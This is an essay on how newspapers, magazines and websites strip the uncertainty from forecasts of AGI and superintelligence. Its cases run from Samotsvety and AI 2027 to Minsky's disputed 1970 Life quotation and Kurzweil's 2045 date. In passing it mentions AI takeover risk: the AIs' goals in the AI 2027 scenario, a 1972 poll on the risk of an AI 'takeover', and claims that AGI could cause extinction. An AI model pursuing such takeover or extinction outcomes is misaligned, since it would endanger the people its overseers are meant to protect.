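# How popular media report forecasts of machine superintelligence, and what happens to their uncertainty

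## What a superintelligence forecast says, and how it becomes a single date

A forecast of machine superintelligence is an estimate of when computers will outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work. Researchers, futurists and company leaders have made such forecasts since the 1960s, and newspapers, magazines and websites have reported them to the public. A careful forecaster spreads the probability over many decades and leaves some chance that the event never happens, but readers often see only a single year, which may be alarmingly close or so distant that the idea seems safe to ignore.

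### What the forecasters are dating

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a person can. Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. Popular articles often use the word for AGI or for something less advanced.

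The word "roughly" in the definition of AGI lets forecasters use different thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a commercial system as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Other forecasters use a conversation test. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly drops the term and forecasts dates for narrower milestones, including the full automation of coding and an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For superintelligence, it requires a system to lead the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional.

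These choices change the forecast date. The AI Futures Project points out that a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a halfway date of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. A single forecaster will also give different years for different milestones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, gave even odds in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) of full coding automation by mid-2028 and of expert-level AI about a year later.

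On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and revise forecasts, the community in the second half of 2026 expected the first "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and the first general AI in November 2030. Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI, even though superintelligence should include general AI. The sum is not strictly valid, because medians don't generally add up and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question, but it is a reason not to treat the three terms as agreed stages in a single sequence.

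### Chances spread over years

A forecaster can express uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive as a probability distribution, which divides 100 percentage points among future years and "never". For example, a forecaster might put 5% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 12% on 2029, 10% on 2030 and 8% on 2031, then spread the other 50% thinly over later decades, with a few points on "never".

The tallest pile marks the modal year, the year the forecaster thinks most likely, which here is 2028. Counting the counters from the left, you reach 50 at the end of 2031, which is the median date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the median as the date by which there is a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. So this forecaster's most likely year comes three years before the median, and the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance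 that the milestone will not arrive in 2028.

Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape, because probability can be concentrated in the next few years but can't fall in the past, and there is no latest possible date. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, gave full coding automation a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His median is five years after his 10% date, but his 90% date is more than 50 years after the median.

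Some forecasts are also conditional. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance, and a median date of 2050 if it happened. Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers put the chance of AGI by 2050 nearer 40% than 50%, and the unconditional median date somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because medians taken across a panel don't multiply exactly.) The dates in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) hold only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it. If that condition is left out, readers can mistake an estimate of what is technically possible for a prediction.

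A scenario is a detailed story of one way events could go, and every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all coming true. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, described this trade-off in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed, and knowingly included specifics it thought unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs in the story end up with.

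### One forecast, three headlines

Samotsvety, a team of forecasters whose record is mostly on geopolitical and technological questions that resolve within a year, met on 21 January 2023 to update its AGI forecast. Eight members took part, and their averages were a 10% chance of AGI by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164 (Samotsvety, 2023).

For this purpose, AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges question a hidden machine and several hidden humans and try to identify the machine. The system passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a third of the real people. The team told its members to follow the spirit of this rule and not worry about edge cases.

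An editor could draw any of these headlines from the averages:

| Headline | Figure behind it | Wait, from January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI could be here by 2026, forecasters say | 10% chance by 2026 | 3 years |
| Forecasters expect human-level AI by 2041 | 50% chance by 2041 | 18 years |
| Human-level AI may not arrive until 2164, forecasters say | 90% chance by 2164 | 141 years |

None of the three headlines is false. Someone who saw only the 2026 headline would expect the machines almost at once, although the team gave that a 10% chance. The 2164 headline alone would lead readers to rule the machines out for their own lifetime and their children's, even though the same eight people gave an 81% chance of AGI by 2100. The 2041 headline is the fairest of the three, but "expect" is a strong word for a 50% chance.

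The averages also hide disagreement. The members' own medians ranged from 2034 to 2060. Two of the eight had no 90% date because they thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that some catastrophe would prevent AGI from ever arriving. The team averaged the other six, so the 90% date of 2164 excludes the two members who most doubted that AGI would ever arrive. One of those two also had the earliest median, 2034. The team said its figure for 2030, a 31% chance, depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan.

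*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives two reasons for caution about Samotsvety's forecasts. The team's members were already interested in AI, and skill at forecasting next year's news may not carry over to radically new events decades away. Samotsvety made much the same points about itself.

*AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) argues that headlines should give the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median date, because AGI could cause human extinction and a treaty to prevent it has to be in place before the danger becomes serious. This is a reasonable way to set a deadline, just as it is reasonable to buy a fire extinguisher when a fire is unlikely. But the headline has to include the "10%", as Colbourn's own title does, because without it the date reads as a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

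### From the forecaster to the rewrite

A forecast typically passes from its author to a press release, then to an article and its headline, and then to other outlets that rewrite the article. Many AI forecasts start with a blog post or a magazine interview instead of a press release. In either case, someone has to choose which number to lead with.

The original source of a forecast usually gives the most complete version. In 2025 the Metaculus page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2027, with a 25% chance by January 2026, a 75% chance by May 2030, and a 2.2% chance of a date after 2200. Two years earlier, the median was January 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported then that the Metaculus crowd predicted a "weak human-like AI" for that month. The article left out the range, and its headline also dropped the word "weak",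 giving "human-like AI by 2026". In July 2023 a blogger at the Lifeboat Foundation reposted the article as *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) and remarked on still being "in the 2029 camp", with superintelligence to follow five years after AGI. The blogger was treating a forecast about a deliberately low bar as a rival date for AGI itself.

Two outlets can also report opposite ends of the same forecast. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI was two to three years away. The French site 24matins used the near end in its headline, *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* ("as early as 2028") (2026), and mentioned 2029 only in the text. Kanchwala (2026) used the far end in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Neither headline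 misquotes Hassabis by much, and they differ by only a year, but the same practice could produce headlines more than a century apart for a forecast as wide as Samotsvety's.

Later retellings can omit the milestone. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates for coding automation earlier. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) names that milestone in its text but not in its headline, so someone who reads only the headline could assume the forecast was about AGI or the end of the world. A different report of shortened timelines, from gentic.news, relied on a researcher's post about what unnamed "forecasters" now believed and could only suggest where such figures typically come from, so readers can't trace the number to anyone.

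Samotsvety's forecast has been misreported more than most. Dilmegani, in *AGI/Singularity*, a compilation of AI predictions last updated in November 2026, dates it to January 2026, three years after it was made, and changes a 10% chance "by 2026" into a 10% chance "in 2026". The wrong date makes the forecast look recent, and the wrong preposition assigns to one year a chance that the team had spread over about three. Dilmegani also treats AGI and the singularity as the same event, and so lists the futurist Ray Kurzweil among the AGI forecasters under 2045, although Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029. Even Epoch AI, the specialist research group that had asked Samotsvety for the update, gave the team's median as 2043 instead of 2041.

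Most of the damage along this route takes one of five forms:

1. A range of dates becomes one year.
2. The earliest possible year, or the most likely one, appears as the expected one.
3. One milestone takes the place of another.
4. A condition, such as "if AGI is ever built", drops out.
5. Surveys, betting markets, company executives and lone futurists merge into "scientists say".

### When forecasters do it themselves

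A forecast can lose its uncertainty before it reaches a reporter. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". The sentence gives no probability, so a newspaper that printed the date without one would have been quoting the company correctly. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis from the AI safety group Redwood Research, had to clarify what the prediction meant before disputing it. Its title replaces "powerful AI" with "AGI" and keeps only the later of the two dates.

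Convenience also plays a part. While the team was writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the contributors, explains that the story stayed centred on 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". The same post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, a useful qualification that a reader who knows only the title won't see. Lifland defended the approach on AXRP, arguing that a concrete story gives critics something definite to dispute and reaches people who would never finish an abstract argument. The team also wrote two endings, partly because it worried that a single one would make it look more confident than it was, but both branch from the same account of 2027.

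## Life magazine in 1970 and the prediction Marvin Minsky denied making

Anthropic and the AI 2027 team published their own dates, so anyone can check the wording. One of the most quoted forecasts from the early decades of AI research can't be checked this way, because it comes from a 1970 Life magazine article rather than the forecaster's own writing. Marvin Minsky, whom the article quoted, denied having said it.

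### What Darrach printed

On 20 November 1970 *Life*, a mass-circulation picture magazine, ran Brad Darrach's long feature *Shaky, the first electronic person*, about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. The article opened with a demonstration in which a scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, stopped at each open door until it found the block, pushed a ramp into place, drove up it and shoved the block off. Darrach took this as proof that machines can think, and then turned to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

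Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine as intelligent overall as an ordinary person would exist "in from three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then teach itself and reach genius level in a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be incalculable. In today's terms, that means AGI between 1973 and 1978, with superintelligence about a year later.

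People who repeat the line usually leave out what Darrach wrote next. He admitted to smiling nervously, as if taken in by "a clever piece of science fiction", and checked the forecast with other AI researchers. Many of them thought the timetable somewhat wishful. "Give us 15 years" was a common reply, which would mean 1985. According to Darrach, they all agreed that such a machine would come and that it could end war and poverty.

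Several pages later, Darrach wrote that many computer scientists thought talk of autonomous computers was "a lot of cybernetic hoopla", and that others seriously doubted circuits would ever reproduce the finer workings of the mind. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that everyone agreed. The doubters may have worked outside AI, since Darrach described most of the first group as hardware engineers. He gave the sceptics one paragraph and named none of them, while Minsky's warnings continue almost to the end of the article.

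Darrach also reported that Shakey understood only about 100 words of written English, and that no program could read a book and learn from it as a person does. He did not mention these limits alongside the claim that a machine might be reading Shakespeare by 1973.

Still, the full article gave readers a range of dates, a second opinion that put the wait at nearly twice the longest estimate in that range, and a paragraph of dissent. Many later reports of AI forecasts have offered less. The bigger problem is that Minsky may not have made the forecast at all.

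### The case against the quotation

In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI predictions to their original sources and found several reasons to distrust this one, including Minsky's own denials. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, reported that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying the quotations. A second historian, Daniel Crevier, described a letter in which Minsky denounced the article. In a 1997 interview, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

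Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, had spent a lot of time with Darrach and was just as angry. Raphael told McCorduck that the team had been switching from one computer system to another throughout the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". If so, the article's opening scene never took place. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

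Other records fit this account. In *Shakey*, a retrospective by AI researchers (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), team member Peter Hart recalls that SRI moved the robot to a more powerful computer in 1970 and began rewriting much of its software around the same time. Hart judges Darrach less harshly than Raphael does, saying the journalist "seemed to hyperventilate a bit".

The task Darrach described was real, though. A page titled *1967* on the robot-history website Cyberneticzoo reproduces photographs from 7 October 1969 in which Shakey has to get up to a box on a platform and push it off. The captions describe the same solution with a ramp. Hart also confirms that the robot used dark baseboards to correct its position, much as Darrach described. Darrach may have put the scene together from film, photographs or the team's descriptions and then written it as if he had seen it himself.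 This is a guess, but it would explain how a false account of a demonstration could contain accurate details.

Other passages are wrong. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, "Ronald Turing". The article also claims that Shakey, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from earth, drilling cores and laying planks across crevices. Crevier commented that the real robot could barely get along a straight corridor. Edward Feigenbaum, writing with Kuipers and colleagues, doubts that Shakey covered even one kilometre in its working life, a distance that would take less than ten minutes at the speed Darrach gave.

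A wrong first name doesn't prove that a quotation is false. The moon passage matters more, because in it Darrach exaggerates what the machine could do. Darrach was also fond of short timetables. He predicts, without attributing the idea to anyone, that a chess program then able to beat some gifted amateurs would probably "master the masters" in four or five years.

### What Minsky said elsewhere

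The denials also have weaknesses. Minsky and Raphael both had a reason to disown the article, since the Pentagon was paying for most AI research and a promise of human-level machines by 1978 would be awkward. Nobody has produced Minsky's letter, and Muehlhauser listed finding a copy among the open questions. Raphael worked in California, so he could speak about what happened at SRI but not about what Minsky told Darrach.

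Minsky's later memory is also unreliable. In the 1997 interview, Minsky recalled sharing the "realism" of John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory. By Minsky's account, McCarthy held that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years with really hard work. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing this view before 1981, or McCarthy stating anything like it before 1977.

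Minsky told a similar story in an interview for the oral-history site Web of Stories. The director Stanley Kubrick, then preparing *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had asked him whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky remembered answering that they would have very good voices but probably wouldn't understand much of what they were saying, and added that this had turned out to be true.

The film came out in 1968, so the conversation must have taken place a few years earlier, when Minsky sounded much more hopeful in print. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for the business magazine *Fortune*, Gilbert Burck (1964) quoted Minsky as saying that in ten years a machine might be able to hold a reasonable conversation. The same article gives Minsky's longer forecast, which appears below with the other statements on record.

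| Year | Minsky's forecast | Date it implies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" | None given; Minsky was 33 | Muehlhauser |
| 1964 | Computers smarter than people in many ways in thirty years | 1994 | Burck |
| 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1992 to 1997 | Muehlhauser |
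| 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | 1973 to 1978 | Darrach; Minsky denied it |
| 1981 | A truly intelligent machine in "four to 400 years" | 1985 to 2381 | Muehlhauser |

The 1970 forecast doesn't match Minsky's earlier ones. In 1964 and 1967 Minsky was forecasting about thirty years ahead, so to have said what Darrach reported, Minsky would have had to bring the date forward by roughly two decades in three years. That isn't impossible, because people talk more loosely to a journalist than they write in a textbook, where the 1967 statement appeared. But the quotation also lacks the kind of condition Minsky attached in *Fortune*, where the conversing machine might take five years "if we work hard" and might never come "if we loaf".

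On balance, the line is poor evidence of what Minsky expected in 1970, and anyone who repeats it should at least mention the denial. Even without the 1970 line, Minsky was not a cautious forecaster. The 1967 statement, which nobody disputes he made, is in his own book and was wrong by any reasonable reading of "a generation".

### What other researchers expected

*Life* gave its readers the impression that AI researchers disagreed about whether the machine would take eight years or 15. A poll taken two years later suggests a far wider spread. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in machine intelligence or close to it, when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. The AI researcher Donald Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the results in the journal *Nature*, and Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973),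 in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, set them out in a table. Of those who answered, 27% expected such machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The median respondent therefore expected a date between 1992 and 2022. Darrach's sources who estimated 15 years belonged with roughly the most optimistic quarter of the field, and the forecast attributed to Minsky was even more extreme. Either researchers' opinions shifted a great deal between 1970 and 1972, or Darrach had talked mostly to optimists.

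AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary of the poll by a research group that collects AI forecasts, notes that Michie said little about the method and that it is unclear who ran the poll. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody asked the respondents how confident they were, so the published results show how much they disagreed with one another but not how uncertain each person was.

Darrach was closer to researchers' actual views on the dangers of AI, whatever Minsky did or did not say about dates. The same respondents split roughly evenly between those who thought the risk of an AI "takeover" negligible and those who thought it substantial. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023), a historical study, describes a conference in the 1970s at which Michie, McCarthy and others discussed threats to humanity from machines of human-comparable intelligence.

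#### Forecasts that came with a range

The mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good was also an optimist, but he stated his uncertainty with some care. Muehlhauser quotes a 1959 report in which Good thought it more likely than not, but not certain, that people would build a really useful artificial brain within the next century. If they did, Good guessed it would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which is 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. Like the modern ranges, this one is lopsided, extending further above 20 years than below.

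Good expected an "explosion" once a machine was capable enough to design a better one. In 1962 he estimated that this would happen in 1978, at a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. By 1970, the year of the *Life* article, he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine", his term for a superintelligence, to 1994, plus or minus ten years.

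So the central date moved from 1979 to 1994 in only 11 years, though the 1959 milestone was vaguer. The last range ended in 2004, and no ultraintelligent machine had been built by then. Readers could still see from the error margins how much delay Good had allowed for. A magazine that wanted a bold superintelligence forecast in 1970 could have printed Good's "between 1984 and 2004", which he stood by.

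In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, the equivalent of "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He said this would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that it amounted to an admission of ignorance. Even this deliberately vague forecast changed in the retelling. A year later a newspaper or magazine article applied the same numbers to domestic robots, and when Minsky repeated the remark in 1981, the range had become four to 400 years.

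McCarthy's remark, however, is not proof of caution in 1970, because by 1977 the field had been through several years of disappointment. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early hopes were much like Minsky's.

#### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Critics also often quote a line from Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The surrounding passage is about which jobs people would still hold in 1980. Simon reasoned from comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else could do it better. He expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had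 the smallest lead, such as those involving rough and irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service.

Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI at all. That reading is generous, because Simon distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what would make economic sense, and comparative advantage still applies when machines can do every job. In context, Simon was not predicting that machines would replace the workforce by 1980, but he was still making a technical claim about what they could do, and that claim failed.

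In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He stuck to the forecast when Burck asked him about it for *Fortune* in 1964. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

#### The people who doubted it

Some of the most respected figures in computing were unpersuaded. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines getting smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" and asked whether he would live to see it.

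In a widely read 1960 paper, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. That left about 15 years for people and computers to do their best work together, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

A popular magazine could report this range of opinion, as *Fortune* had done six years before *Life*. Burck told its readers that AI researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously", even about what they had already achieved, and sorted them into conservative extremists, moderates and optimistic extremists. He placed Simon and Minsky in the last group. Before them he discussed Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that beat him. Samuel thought that businessmen might be talking with computers about problems in twenty years or so, but that building a reasonable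 copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Burck also quoted two researchers who compared their field to pioneers at the edge of a new continent who had tested their axes only on twigs. They warned that the continent might be "two light-years across".

### How critics took up the line

The *Life* quotation has since become a stock example of AI hype because it has a famous name, vivid details and a deadline that passed long ago. It also suits a familiar argument. The editor Michael Shermer wrote in his 2006 introduction to Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, a critique of the field in *Skeptic* magazine, that computer scientists and futurists had for decades been promising that human-level AI would arrive soon. A reader who half-remembers "three to eight years" will find that claim convincing.

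Recent versions omit Minsky's denial and nearly everything Darrach printed around the quotation. *This week in The History of AI* on AIWS.net, the website of a group called the AI World Society, calls the line Minsky's "bold claim" and leaves out the researchers who said they would need 15 years. Darrach's article was notorious for getting names wrong, and this version adds a new mistake by calling the robot "Shakey the Dog".

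Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in an online archive of failed AI predictions, reduces the forecast further, to a "predicted arrival" of 1978, and marks the case closed. Using the last year of the range is a fair way to judge whether a forecast has failed, since it gives the forecaster the longest time to be right. But "1978" alone omits the "by", much as Dilmegani's list did with Samotsvety's 2026. According to the entry, the prediction relied on rapid progress in symbolic AI, the approach of programming a computer with explicit rules, but the words attributed to Minsky contain no such reasoning.

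A second entry in Boys Who Cried AI covers Minsky's genuine 1967 statement. It converts "within a generation" to 1997 because people commonly take a generation to be thirty years, so here, at least, readers can see how the archive got the date.

These are small sites, and neither proves much about AI criticism in general, but they show that critics can drop the uncertainty in a forecast just as enthusiasts do. Enthusiasts may do it to make the machine seem close, and critics to make the researchers look foolish. SRI's history page, *Shakey the Robot*, still cites *Life*'s "first electronic person" as a sign of public interest in the robot, although Raphael regarded the article as a betrayal.

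Even without the disputed line, Simon's 1957 talk and Minsky's 1967 book are enough to show that prominent founders of AI expected far too much too soon, and Muehlhauser agrees that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. The evidence that AI researchers *always* overpromise is much weaker. Most early papers in the field gave no dates, and doubters had less reason than optimists to publish one. Only five of the 65 individual forecasts in a collection Muehlhauser examined came from the first generation of AI scientists, and its compilers may also have missed forecasts made outside their own circles.

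The record after 1973 supports the charge even less. Muehlhauser found few experts in that period who treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the same collection holds only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of the rest was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. In it, the AI researcher Patrick Winston complained of being "whipsawed by our history" of exaggeration. Two years later, with investment still climbing, senior researchers on a conference panel warned their colleagues against promising too much again, and coined the phrase "AI winter" for what would happen if they did.

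## Ray Kurzweil, the year 2045 and the Time cover of 2011

People kept naming dates after the warnings of the 1980s. In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would soon produce intelligence greater than our own, an event he called the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected it within thirty years. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, and he gave specific dates so that his own deadline would not keep moving: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

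Vinge's range spans 25 years, and he favoured no year within it. He also gave no probability, and "surprised" could mean anything from a 5% to about a 25% chance of being wrong. The range covers several routes to the same event, including computer networks that "wake up" and people so closely linked to machines that they count as superhuman.

Vinge also wrote of the singularity that "maybe it won't happen at all". At a 1992 workshop, most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that computer hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, and another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If the second minority was right, Vinge said, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never arrive.

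Later accounts repeated Vinge's thirty-year figure but left out his range. Lev Grossman's cover story on the singularity in Time (2011) quotes only the opening of Vinge's abstract, "within 30 years". Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge* lists a "predicted arrival" of 2023 and marks the case closed. That is fair to the abstract, where Vinge predicted the technology within thirty years. But his more careful sentence gives a range ending in 2030, which has not passed as of late 2026.

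### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, named single years, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. Vinge's singularity begins with the first superhuman intelligence, while Kurzweil's comes when machine intelligence is a billion times greater than human intelligence. Kurzweil expected a computer to surpass people soon after matching them, so 2029 is the date to compare with Vinge's range, and it falls just inside it.

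Kurzweil set out the reasoning for 2045 in a best-selling book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It has four steps:

1. Computing gets cheaper at an exponential rate. Kurzweil measured how much computation $1,000 would buy and found that by 2005 the amount was doubling every year, with the doubling time itself slowly shrinking. A personal computer could then do about a billion (10^9) calculations per second.
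2. The brain does a certain amount of computation. Moravec had estimated that matching the image processing in a small patch of the retina would take a billion computer instructions per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that patch, which gives roughly 10^14 per second. Estimates from hearing and from the cerebellum came to 10^14 and 10^15, and Kurzweil adopted 10^16 to be on the safe side.
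3. Ten billion people, at 10^16 calculations per second each, come to 10^26 for the whole human race.
4. By the mid-2040s, Kurzweil projected, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and the world would be spending $1 trillion a year on computers. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil chose the threshold in the last step. On the same projections, each year's new computers would equal all human brains combined by the early 2030s, but he did not think that would expand intelligence profoundly enough to count. A threshold of a million times human intelligence would have put the date at about 2040, and a trillion times would have put it at about 2050.

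The 2029 date depends on a different argument. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain by around 2020, and thought the software would take about a decade longer. He expected researchers to develop it by reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its methods from scans and models and copying them. The decade was his own judgment, because trends in computer prices can't show how long that work would take.

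#### If the brain estimate is wrong

If the brain does 1,000 times as much computation as Kurzweil assumed, computers would need about ten more doublings to reach the same threshold, because ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. At one doubling a year, that would delay the singularity from 2045 to 2055. Kurzweil put the delay at only eight years because he expected the doublings to speed up. The table also covers larger errors and a slower rate of one doubling every two years.

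| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Extra doublings | Kurzweil's own delay | One doubling a year | One every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2053 | 2055 | 2065 |
| 1 million | 20 | 2060 | 2065 | 2085 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 2066 | 2075 | 2105 |

Kurzweil was right that his date does not depend much on the brain estimate, but it depends far more on the growth rate. Going from 10^9 calculations per second in 2005 to 10^26 in 2045 takes about 56 doublings in 40 years, or one every eight and a half months. If the doubling time had stayed at one year, $1,000 would not buy that much computation until about 2061. Grossman's article in *Time* gives the doubling time as "every couple of years", so a reader using that figure would get a date of about 2118, more than 70 years after Kurzweil's.

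The forecast also assumes that the growth continues, and that enough computation, with the right software, amounts to intelligence. Kurzweil could therefore have given a range of dates, and had even worked out some of the possible delays. But he reduced the forecast to one year himself, before journalists reported it. He wrote "I set the date for the Singularity" and gave the year as 2045.

### What Time put on its cover

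The *Time* issue of 21 February 2011 carried the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Kurzweil's date comes from a calculation of how much machine intelligence there would be by then, but the cover line links the year to immortality instead and doesn't mention machines.

Kurzweil believed that superintelligent machines would solve ageing, or that people would by then be able to move their minds into computers, so anyone who lived until the singularity might not have to die. Grossman calls this "an attempted handoff". Immortality is thus a hoped-for consequence of the singularity, with medical and philosophical problems of its own, and Grossman doesn't say that it will arrive in 2045. An essay on Kurzweil's health books in The New York Review of Books also linked the two, giving 2045 as his date for the advance that would make immortality feasible.

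Grossman's article is more careful than the cover. He attributes the dates to Kurzweil, with phrases such as "according to his calculations", and says that many people consider the singularity a fantasy, or a Silicon Valley version of the Rapture. He points out that the AI of 2011 could master only narrow tasks, such as chess or interpreting search queries. He gives the biologist Dennis Bray several sentences to argue that living cells can adopt far more states than electronic circuits. Near the end, he concedes that these ideas might one day look as dated as Disney's Tomorrowland.

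The doubts in the article are about whether machines can think at all, or whether they would be conscious. Grossman quotes nobody who thinks human-level AI is possible but expects it much later than Kurzweil does. The only other timetable in the article is faster than Kurzweil's. It comes from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, who hoped to have a complete virtual human brain running in ten years. Even Kurzweil objected that someone would then have to educate it. A reader could conclude that the singularity would happen in about 2045 or not at all.

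Grossman also compares the singularity to a weather forecast to argue that it isn't science fiction. Weather forecasters usually give a percentage chance of rain, but neither Kurzweil nor *Time* gave a percentage for 2045.

Other outlets changed the predicted event again when they retold the story. Within a few days, The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* had replaced the end of death with human obsolescence. Its summary line said that our species "may become obsolete by 2045, says the magazine", crediting the prediction to *Time*, although the text below correctly names Kurzweil as the forecaster.

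### Approval, and the complaint of credulity

Supporters welcomed the attention. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, was pleased with the "prominent and generally favorable coverage". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* noted that *Time* had used the same cover in all its editions worldwide, and called it the most mainstream endorsement the singularity had yet received. In Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity*, the writer was "mildly startled" to see the headline in an airport, and found the article respectful towards people who believed in the singularity.

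Critics had been complaining for some time that the press was too respectful of Kurzweil. The biologist P. Z. Myers was "completely baffled" by his popularity because he thought the claims collapsed under even casual examination. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, made the case at length in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Rennie did not dispute Kurzweil's brilliance as an inventor, but he objected that people still treated him as an oracle although most of his predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to prove wrong.

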